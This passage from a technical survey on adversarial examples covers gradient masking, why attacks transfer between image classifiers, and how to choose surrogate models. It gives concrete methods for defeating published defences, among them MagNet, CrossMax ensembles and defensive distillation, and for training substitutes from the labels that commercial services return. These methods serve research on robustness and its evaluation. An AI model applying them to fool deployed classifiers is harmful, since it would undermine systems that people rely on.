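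Their measurements fit this account. On the undefended Inception v3, a single-step attack achieved 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack did, compared with 7% on the trained version. The cosine similarity between the directions of the two attacks also fell, from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average norm was larger in the trained network, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, whereas distillation shrinks the gradient.

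Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training had made the attack itself produce weaker examples. If the network had merely learned to resist the particular changes it met in training, examples made on it should have fooled other networks just as often. But undefended Inception v4 got 39.2% wrong when the examples came from undefended Inception v3, and only 31.1% wrong when they came from the adversarially trained version.

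Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. An MNIST network trained that way kept over 90% accuracy against the randomised single-step attack, but only 18% against 20-step PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success with ensemble adversarial training, which includes adversarial examples generated on other models. The network cannot weaken those examples by changing the shape of its own loss.

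### Masking built into the defence

In single-step training, a network learns to have misleading gradients. Other defences mask gradients through their design, sometimes unintentionally. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call this obfuscated gradients and distinguish three kinds in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The examples below are all CIFAR-10 defences without added adversarial training, attacked with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

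| Kind | Cause | Example | Accuracy after their attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | An operation with no usable derivative, or numerical errors | Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 0% |
| Stochastic gradients | Randomness when the model runs | Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computation | PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one | 9% |

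The rounding in defensive distillation counts as a shattered gradient under these definitions, because it is a numerical error and does not come from a long chain of computation.

Each kind has its own workaround. For thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues used the real defence to get the output, but replaced the encoding with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. For PixelDefend, they treated the clean-up stage as if it returned the image unchanged, which is roughly true of any stage meant to remove only small disturbances. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, which also defeated the random resizing and padding described earlier.

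Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attacks, but without mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and partially defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and they could not lower the accuracy of either below what its designers had claimed.

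In one case, a transfer attack had already exposed the problem. The thermometer encoding paper combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under its own white-box attack. It also reported that examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced accuracy to 67%, so the 80% figure had to be too high. Athalye and colleagues' attack later reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

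### Ensemble everything everywhere

Gradient masking still misleads researchers. In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "ensemble everything everywhere". It makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Separate classifiers then make predictions from several of the network's layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. CrossMax rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes one of the higher scores for each class, but not the highest.

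The defence seemed more credible than most because its gradients looked meaningful. When an attacker started from a blank image and followed the gradient towards "cat", cat-like features appeared. Robust models often have this property, but fragile ones can too.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. They began with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that the defence's designers had also used. Each later row of the table adds to the attack in the row above.

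| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD on the full defence, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with a margin-based loss and more computation | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from a transfer attack. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, made adversarial examples on that version, and tested them on the full defence. These examples worked better than examples made on the full defence, whereas they should have failed if CrossMax had been a source of real robustness. CrossMax had therefore been masking the gradient. This attack differs from the transfer attacks in the previous section because the surrogate was the target's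 own network with one part replaced, and the attacker needed the target's parameters to build it.

Combining the two best attacks brought accuracy down to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100. These figures are rough, since they come from 100 test images per dataset and have standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points over repeated runs, but the fall from 61.8% is far too large to be noise.

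The first version of the evaluation also had a bug. It ran the attack in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 10 times the budget. Fort found the mistake, and the figures above come from the corrected version. To prevent a repeat, Zhang and colleagues had their PGD attack save its finished images to disk, then used a separate program to compare them with the original images and test them on the unmodified defence.

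## Why an example made for one model fools another

A transfer attacker follows the surrogate's gradient without knowing the target's. The attack can still work if the two gradients point in roughly similar directions.

### The first-order formula

Write $\hat g$ for the surrogate's input gradient at the original image, $g$ for the target's, and δ for the attacker's change. If δ is small, the target's loss rises by about $g\cdot\delta$: multiply the change in each pixel value by the target's gradient for that value, and add up the results. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope and ignores its bends. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε takes the step that raises the surrogate's loss fastest, $\delta = \varepsilon\hat g/\|\hat g\|_2$. The target's loss then rises by about

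$$\Delta\ell \;\approx\; \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} \;=\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and tested it. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. A white-box attacker steps along $g$ itself, where the cosine is 1, and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box rise that the transfer attacker keeps.

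If the budget is ε = 0.5, the target's gradient has norm 4, and the cosine between the step and that gradient is 0.3, the transferred step raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the norm were 0.4, the rise would be only 0.06. A random step also does little, because two directions in a space of many dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between the gradient and a random direction is typically about 1/√3072, or 0.018, in size. With a gradient of norm 4, a random step changes the loss by about 0.036 and is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

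The table shows these steps applied to the earlier cat image, which started with a loss of 0.42 and a probability of 0.66 for cat.

| Direction of the step | Target's gradient norm | Cosine | Rise in loss | Probability of cat afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own gradient | 4 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.09 |
| Surrogate's gradient | 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Random (when it raises the loss) | 4 | 0.018 | 0.036 | 0.63 |
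| Target's own gradient | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| Surrogate's gradient | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

At a cosine of 0.3, the step has about 17 times the effect of a random one, even though the two directions are about 73 degrees apart.

Under an L∞ budget, the attacker moves every pixel value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the surrogate's gradient, so the attack's success depends on where that sign matches the sign of the target's gradient. If the signs agree on pixels that hold 60% of the target's total gradient (the sum of its absolute values) and disagree on the rest, the transfer attack raises the target's loss by 60% − 40% = 20% of what a white-box attack would.

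A defence can therefore resist transfer by making the target less sensitive, which lowers $\|g\|_2$, or by turning the target's gradient away from those of likely surrogates, which lowers the cosine. Only lower sensitivity also helps against a white-box attacker, whose cosine is always 1. The sensitivity has to fall throughout the perturbation budget, because a gradient that vanishes only at the original image, as with defensive distillation, only makes the formula estimate the loss poorly.

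*DRIFT* (2025) uses misalignment as a defence. It trains a set of image filters so that the gradients through different filters disagree. Its main theorem bounds the rate at which an example made on one filter succeeds against the others. The bound is proportional to ε, to the size of the gradients and to their average agreement. The theorem covers only examples made on a single filter, so it doesn't rule out an attack that uses the gradients of all the filters together.

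*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) adapts a bound on transfer that also allows for bends in the loss. For small budgets, the bound grows with

$$\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right)+\beta\varepsilon^2$$

where $B$ limits the size of both models' gradients, $S$ limits the cosine between them, and β limits how quickly the gradients change from point to point. If $S$ falls from 1 to 0, the bracket shrinks only from 2 to about 1.71, whereas halving $B$ halves the whole first term. Smaller gradients thus improve this guarantee more than misaligned ones do, although actual transfer may fall faster than the bound.

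### Measuring the alignment

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 digits and each surrogate on a different 5,900, and sent no queries to the target. They used six kinds of learning algorithm, each with either strong or weak regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training and tends to make the learned function smoother.

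In each of the five kinds of algorithm that have gradients, the strongly regularised version had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack than the weakly regularised one. Gradient size is a guide to vulnerability only within one kind of algorithm, since the weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients of all the classifiers but was not the most vulnerable.

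As the formula predicts, surrogate–target pairs with better-aligned gradients (a higher cosine) had a higher ratio of errors under transfer to errors under white-box attack. The correlation was statistically significant.

Demontis and colleagues also measured how much the surrogate's loss at a given point varies when they retrain the surrogate on a different sample of data, which the formula does not include. If the loss varies a lot, an attack may climb a peak that exists only in that surrogate. Strongly regularised surrogates varied less and produced examples that transferred better on average, even when trained on a fifth of the data. The main findings also held for detectors of malicious Android apps.

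Adversarial examples can transfer even without aligned gradients. Random forests have no gradients, yet examples from most other models fooled them on the digit task. In one tree, a digit counted as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack flipped the label by raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack shifts almost every pixel slightly, so it crosses many such thresholds even though it does not target them. On the malware task, where the attacker could add only a few features to each app, the forests were much harder to fool.

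These were small classifiers with two classes. On photographs, transfer between ordinary networks is often weak. Wang, Ge and colleagues ran a ten-step attack at 16/255 on ResNet-50. The resulting examples fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, but they fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5% of images and a vision transformer, which has a very different architecture, on 7.5%.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) also found that an attack's success depended strongly on which surrogate was paired with which target. Transfer was more common between detectors that had started from the same pretrained network.

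### Many shared directions

If only the exact gradient direction fooled a model, small differences between models would usually prevent transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues asked how many mutually perpendicular directions would also fool a model.

Their method uses the fact that the squared cosines between one vector and a set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. At most 1/α² such directions can therefore each have a cosine of α or more with the gradient. In the earlier example, the best step raises the loss by 2.0. If a rise of 0.4 is enough to change the label, a direction needs a cosine of only 0.2, so up to 25 perpendicular directions can change it.

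The researchers built such sets for MNIST digits. For each image, they tried several values of the required rise, kept the set with the most directions that fooled the surrogate, and tested those directions on the target. The table gives averages for two pairs of networks.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fooled the surrogate | 44.28 | 15.18 |
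| Of these, directions that also fooled the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the surrogate | 99% | 80% |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fooled the target | 89% | 63% |

The random mixtures show that the adversarial examples fill a continuous region of many dimensions. Convolutional networks, which are closer to the image classifiers used in practice, shared far fewer directions. The perturbation budget ε was also large, an L2 norm of 5, or about 46 of 255 brightness steps per pixel if spread evenly. By the formula, the number of available directions grows with the square of ε, so halving ε would leave about a quarter of them.

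By a related calculation, if an attacker can change an image only within a random subspace with 50 of 500 dimensions, the gradient typically keeps about √(50/500), or 32%, of its length, so the attacker needs roughly three times the L2 budget for the same rise. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confined attacks on ImageNet photographs to subspaces of different sizes. Their success could be predicted from the budget, the share of dimensions available and the success of an unrestricted attack.

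Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far they could move from a digit before each model changed its label. Between two undefended networks, the average gap between these distances in the adversarial direction was 0.32. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63, still much less than the 1.64 needed to fool the surrogate. An attacker who goes past the surrogate's boundary by more than the gap fools the target too, which helps explain why high-confidence examples transfer well. The boundaries were also close in random directions and towards digits from other classes, so the models had learned similar boundaries in general.

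### When examples do not transfer

The training data can lead unrelated models to similar decision boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a perturbation that uses no model. They shifted each 3 in MNIST towards the average 7 and each 7 towards the average 3, by an L2 distance of 4. A person could still read the digits, but a linear model's accuracy dropped from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%.

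The researchers could also stop transfer by changing the data. This is the constructed task mentioned earlier, in which two accurate but fragile models do not share adversarial examples. They started with a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values. Both distinguished 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

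They then allowed negative pixel values and marked two pixels in the centre of each image. The two pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so the sign of their product identified the digit perfectly, although neither pixel was informative by itself. The quadratic model learned to use this product, which the linear model could not do.

Both models remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model and a sign change in the central pixels fooled the quadratic one, but neither perturbation fooled the other model. In the formula, each gradient was large but the cosine between them was close to zero. An attacker could still fool both models at once by adding the two perturbations. The task is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has this property.

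### Non-robust features

The mark in the centre is an extreme case of a pattern that predicts the label but can be reversed by a small change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs are full of such patterns, and that an adversarial example made for one model fools another because both models have learned the same patterns.

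They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can make it point to the wrong one. Suppose a faint texture that changes pixel brightness by only two steps appeared only in photographs of cats. It would help a classifier, but an attacker allowed to change each pixel by four steps could erase it and add a texture typical of dogs. Ordinary training optimises only for accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using the texture.

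To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person.

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say cat.
2. Alter the photograph slightly so that an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

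When the researchers chose the wrong classes at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing. The small perturbations must therefore have contained information about what real cats look like.

When the wrong classes are chosen at random, a little visible information about the chosen class could leak into the altered photographs. Gabriel Goh, another researcher, confirmed that this leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment addresses the problem by assigning every photograph of a given class to the same wrong class. A network that relied on visible shapes would then learn to give every dog the same wrong label, and would do worse than guessing on the test photographs. The accuracy was still 43.7%.

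To link this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the second version of the dataset, with perturbations made on a ResNet-50. The more an architecture learned from this dataset, the more often adversarial examples from a ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained version of it. This would be expected if transfer depends on shared features, though five architectures are a small sample.

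### Examples that transfer to nothing

Preetum Nakkiran responded in 2019 by constructing adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. His attack lowers one network's loss for a wrong label while keeping a group of similar networks predicting the original label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both experiments in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. Standard perturbations gave accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, fairly close to the original results, but Nakkiran's gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance level.

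The non-transferable examples were also less stable. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes to both kinds. Standard examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferable ones went back to the correct label. They call the non-transferable examples "adversarial bugs", quirks of one set of parameters.

They then estimated how common such bugs are among the examples that PGD finds. They checked whether each successful example noticeably changed the outputs of four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points. The table shows the share of successful examples that hardly affected the other networks, both for normal training and for sharpness-aware minimisation, which keeps the loss low even when the parameters shift slightly.

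| Budget | Normal training | Sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

So many examples at very small budgets affect only one network, while nearly all those at 8/255 also affect others. Bugs also tend to lie where the loss curves sharply, which fits the finding of Demontis and colleagues that surrogates with unstable losses transfer poorly. But Crawford and colleagues use transfer to decide which examples exploit features, so the table isn't independent evidence that features cause transfer. The first-order formula also implies that a larger budget should affect other networks more.

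Other researchers accept the relabelling result but dispute what the networks learned from it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if features are as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, and it disputes that non-robust features meet this test. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to accidental patterns in the dataset. *Defense That Attacks* offers a related explanation for the strength of adversarially trained surrogates: they rely more on meaningful parts of the image than ordinary models do.

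### Features that share the same space

A more recent explanation starts from how networks store features. A layer with a few hundred dimensions may represent thousands of features, each as a direction. That many directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this packing superposition and the side effects interference. Interference is small on natural images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can make it add up. If 100 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.05, activating each by 0.1 raises the reading for "cat" by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though the attacker hasn't activated "cat" directly.

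Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. They also suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment activate combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, which would explain how a new network can learn something real from them.

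In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to transfer. They trained small networks, with fewer internal dimensions than classes, to find which class had the most evidence in the input. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs occurred in pairs, the arrangements were more alike and transfer rose to 33%. When a single pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were almost identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

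Adversarial examples can transfer between two networks that use different internal directions. Stevinson and colleagues prove that if one network's arrangement of internal directions is a rotated copy of the other's, the best attack on the input is the same for both. An attack that changes the internal activations directly is not guaranteed to transfer, because the rotation moves the directions it relies on. This fits *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), in which attacks on input data transfer but attacks on internal representations do not. Even so, attacks on input images often transfer poorly between vision-language models.

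### Predictions that separate the accounts

The first-order formula uses the cosine without explaining its value, so it is compatible with any of these explanations. The explanations lead to different predictions about what raises or lowers the cosine, and about how else adversarial examples behave.

If adversarial examples were only accidents of one training run, they should not transfer, and a new network should learn nothing from training on them. This is true of Nakkiran's examples but not of standard PGD examples at 8/255.

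Large perturbations may also transfer because they damage an image so much that any model makes mistakes on it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues warn that untargeted success at 16/255 may partly reflect this. Damage alone should rarely make a second model choose the particular label the attacker wanted, and it should matter much less at 4/255. They therefore recommend using targeted attacks or small perturbation budgets to measure shared directions.

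The explanations based on non-robust features and superposition are harder to tell apart, because both attribute transfer to the training data. One way to distinguish them is to increase a network's capacity while keeping the data the same. The network should still learn any brittle patterns that predict the label, and so stay fragile, but it should become less fragile if the cause is interference between features in superposition.

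In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, the vulnerability disappeared once every class had its own dimension, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Every input value in that task was real evidence for its class, so the data had no non-robust features. The experiment therefore shows that superposition can cause adversarial examples without such features, but not that it is the main cause in photographs.

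Their results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. In networks that compressed ten classes into two dimensions just before the output, interference between classes had a correlation of 0.89 with an attack's side effects on other classes. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, yet attacks still succeeded. Interference in that layer therefore explains little about the attacks on the ten-dimensional networks, though interference in earlier layers might explain more.

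The two explanations may also describe the same process. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack together and so less interference. On a synthetic dataset with known robust and non-robust features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. A direct test on photographs would require varying superposition in a full-sized network while keeping the data fixed, which Gorton and Lewis had no way to do. They could only show that the internal activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks were easier to break down into separate features, which is indirect evidence of less superposition.

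## Choosing the surrogate

A useful surrogate must be easy enough to attack and similar enough to the target. If PGD cannot fool the surrogate within the budget, there is little to transfer. If the surrogate's gradient is almost perpendicular to the target's, the attack changes the image in ways that hardly affect the target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) splits these requirements into four in a lower bound on transfer. For a given target, the bound rises if the attack fools the surrogate more often, if the surrogate makes fewer ordinary errors, if the two gradients are better aligned, and if the surrogate's loss is smoother, so that its gradient changes less from point to point.

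If the target has a defence, an undefended surrogate is easy to attack but may be unlike the target. Giving the surrogate the same defence makes it more similar but also harder to attack.

### Public models and undefended baselines

The easiest surrogate to obtain is a model that someone else has already trained for the task and published. The choice of model strongly affects how well the examples transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa made adversarial examples on small undefended ImageNet classifiers, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on larger ones. DenseNet-201 normally labels 74.80% of the images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 8.45% on examples from the smaller DenseNet-121, but only to 34.25% on examples from a small vision transformer. The model with the most similar name is not always the best surrogate. MobileNetV3 takes parts of its design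 from the EfficientNet family, and examples from EfficientNet-B0 cut its accuracy to 5.35%, compared with 21.30% for examples from MobileNetV2.

Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. Zhang, Hu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 in several ways and found that the types of augmentation that gave the most accurate surrogates were the worst for transfer. They ran PGD on each surrogate with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Examples made on the surrogate with ordinary training fooled a ResNet-50 target 54.3% of the time. The rate fell to 13.5% when the surrogate was trained with a strong form of CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another.

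*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) reports that networks taken from partway through training made better surrogates than finished ones. They did more damage than a surrogate with the target's own architecture and training procedure, which researchers had assumed was the worst case for a defender. Chance also affects how well a surrogate works. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), two surrogates that differed only in their random starting weights had noticeably different transfer rates over 100 target models.

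The undefended baseline is closer to a defended target than most public models, because it differs from the target only in lacking the defence. Carlini and Wagner used such a surrogate against defensive distillation. This choice works well against defences that spoil the gradient but leave the boundaries between labels roughly where they were. If a defence moves the boundaries, as adversarial training does, attacks made on the baseline can transfer very poorly.

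### A copy of the defence

An attacker who knows which defence the target uses can train their own copy of it. Carlini and Wagner (2017) used this approach in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* to defeat MagNet, which places auto-encoders in front of a classifier. An auto-encoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and one trained on ordinary images reproduces unusual ones badly.

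MagNet uses auto-encoders as detectors and reformers. The detectors reject an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction. The reformers pass the reconstruction to the classifier in place of the image, which should remove small perturbations. The defender trains several reformers and picks one at random. MagNet's designers claimed robustness only against an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters but not those of the auto-encoders.

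Carlini and Wagner trained 32 auto-encoders of their own, separate from the defender's 16. To produce a chosen wrong label $t$, they searched for the image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j f\left(R_j(x')\right) + d\sum_j \max\left(D_j(x')-\tau_j,\,0\right)$$

Here $R_j(x')$ is the image after reformer $j$, $D_j(x')$ is the score from detector $j$, and $\tau_j$ is that detector's rejection threshold. The first sum applies $f$, the margin function from their earlier attack with its parameter κ, to every reformed version of the image. The second sum is zero when all the detectors accept the image. The constants $c$ and $d$ weight the two sums against the size of the change.

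To allow for differences between their copy and the original, they set κ to 1, so that the wrong label would score higher than the others by a margin, and made their copies of the detectors strict enough to reject 1% of ordinary images. MagNet's own detectors reject 0.1%, so an image that passes the stricter copies is likely to pass the originals too.

The examples fooled MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. In a trial of every pair of digits, only the attempt to turn a 7 into a 6 failed. The mean L2 distance from the original image was 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an unprotected classifier. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.45 changes each colour value by about 2 of 255 brightness steps. MagNet made the attacker use somewhat larger changes, but keeping its parameters secret gave it almost no protection.

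Only the auto-encoders had to be copied, because the claim already covered attackers who knew the classifier. An attacker without that knowledge would have had a harder task. Carlini and Wagner still recommend that anyone who relies on secret parameters test the defence by attacking a copy of it, because an attacker who doesn't know them can do better than transferring examples from an unsecured model.

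### A substitute trained on the target's answers

An attacker who doesn't know the defence, or has no training data, can train a surrogate to imitate the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed how to do this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), using a few images and the labels that the target returns. They call the surrogate a substitute.

1. Collect a small set of typical images, such as ten of each digit.
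2. Choose an architecture that suits the task, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on these labels.
5. Make a new image from each one in the set and add it to the set. Then repeat from step 3.

In step 5, the attacker moves each value of an image $x$ by a small amount λ, usually 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x F(x)_{O(x)}\right)$$

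$O(x)$ is the label from the target, and $F(x)_{O(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that label. The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels there give the most information about its boundaries. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the substitute failed to learn. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six.

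They tested the attack on three commercial services that trained classifiers on customers' data. They uploaded MNIST, let each service choose how to train, and then attacked the resulting classifier with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.3.

| Service | Images the attacker started with | Substitute | Examples the service got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind | 150 MNIST test digits | Neural network | 84.24% |
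| MetaMind | 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad | Neural network | 78.72% |
| Amazon | 100 MNIST test digits | Logistic regression | 96.19% |
| Google | 100 MNIST test digits | Logistic regression | 88.94% |

The Amazon and Google attacks took 800 queries each. Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression, like the substitute, which helps explain the high rate. A neural-network substitute with the same number of queries reached a rate of 87.44%.

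A substitute need not be accurate to produce adversarial examples that transfer. The one that began with trackpad drawings labelled only 67.00% of the MNIST test digits correctly. On a set of German traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71.42% accuracy.

The rates in the table are high partly because the conditions were easy. A budget of 0.3 is about 76 of 255 brightness steps, and the three classifiers got 5% to 8% of the digits wrong even without an attack. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) also points out that the Google service trained models on customers' own data. Google trained its ready-made image recogniser, Cloud Vision, on a large collection of its own data, and a substitute for it may be much harder to train.

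A substitute learns the target's labels without copying its masked gradients. The fast gradient sign method failed when Papernot and colleagues applied it directly to networks protected by defensive distillation. It worked through a substitute at all three distillation temperatures they tried, because the substitute had ordinary gradients.

### Defended surrogates for defended targets

The surrogate that is easiest to attack is often a poor choice. The PGD examples that Wang, Zheng and colleagues made on a standard ResNet-50 fooled an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 0.4% of images at 4/255. The best of six attacks designed for transfer reached only 2.2%. A shared architecture therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. PGD examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images.

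Adversarially trained surrogates were more effective against adversarially trained targets. The table gives the share of images that each target misclassified, with white-box results in brackets.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | (32.2%) | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | (14.2%) | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | (42.0%) | 5.4% |
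| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | (32.4%) |

The transfer rates range from 1.4% to 13.6%, with a mean of 5.8%. They are low because the targets resist attack well, but they are more serious as a share of the white-box success rate. Examples from Swin-B fooled ViT-B about a third as often as a white-box attack did. For the standard ResNet-50 and its trained counterpart, that share is about 1%.

OPS, the strongest of the attacks designed for transfer, averaged a 5.9% success rate between these trained classifiers, almost the same as plain PGD, though it had been five times as effective as PGD between standard classifiers. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the trained classifiers share weaknesses that a simple attack can exploit. But OPS was much worse than PGD at fooling the trained surrogates themselves, with success rates of 4.4% to 17.4%, so it had fewer successes to transfer.

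The much larger experiments of Fenaux and colleagues support choosing a defended surrogate when the target is defended. On ImageNet at 4/255, undefended surrogates raised the error rate of defended targets by 1.7 percentage points on average over nine attacks, while three defended surrogates raised it by 3.4 to 4.4. The surrogate's degree of robustness mattered less, showing no consistent relationship with transfer across ten defended CIFAR-10 surrogates that ranged from among the least robust to the most.

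They also found that an attack called LGV can undo the surrogate's defence. LGV trains the surrogate further before the attack, at a high learning rate and without adversarial examples. It raised the error rate of undefended targets by 89.5 points through the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, almost as much as through undefended surrogates. No other attack through that surrogate raised it by more than 27 points. Fenaux and colleagues think the extra training makes the defended surrogate more like an undefended one.

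### Sensitivity maps

Wang, Zheng and colleagues looked for the shared weaknesses with what they call adversarial sensitivity maps. To make a map for a classifier and an image, they compute the input gradient and replace each entry with +1 if it is above $10^{-5}$, −1 if it is below $-10^{-5}$, and 0 otherwise. The map records where a change would affect the loss and in which direction, but not by how much.

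Two classifiers are compared by the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 images. A made-up example with eight pixel values shows how this works.

| Classifier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, A | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained, B | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard, C | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

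A and B each have four nonzero entries and agree at three values, so their cosine is 3/(2 × 2) = 0.75. A and C agree at two values and disagree at two, so their cosine is 0. An attack on C changes eight values. Four of them have no effect on A, and the effects of the other four on A cancel out.

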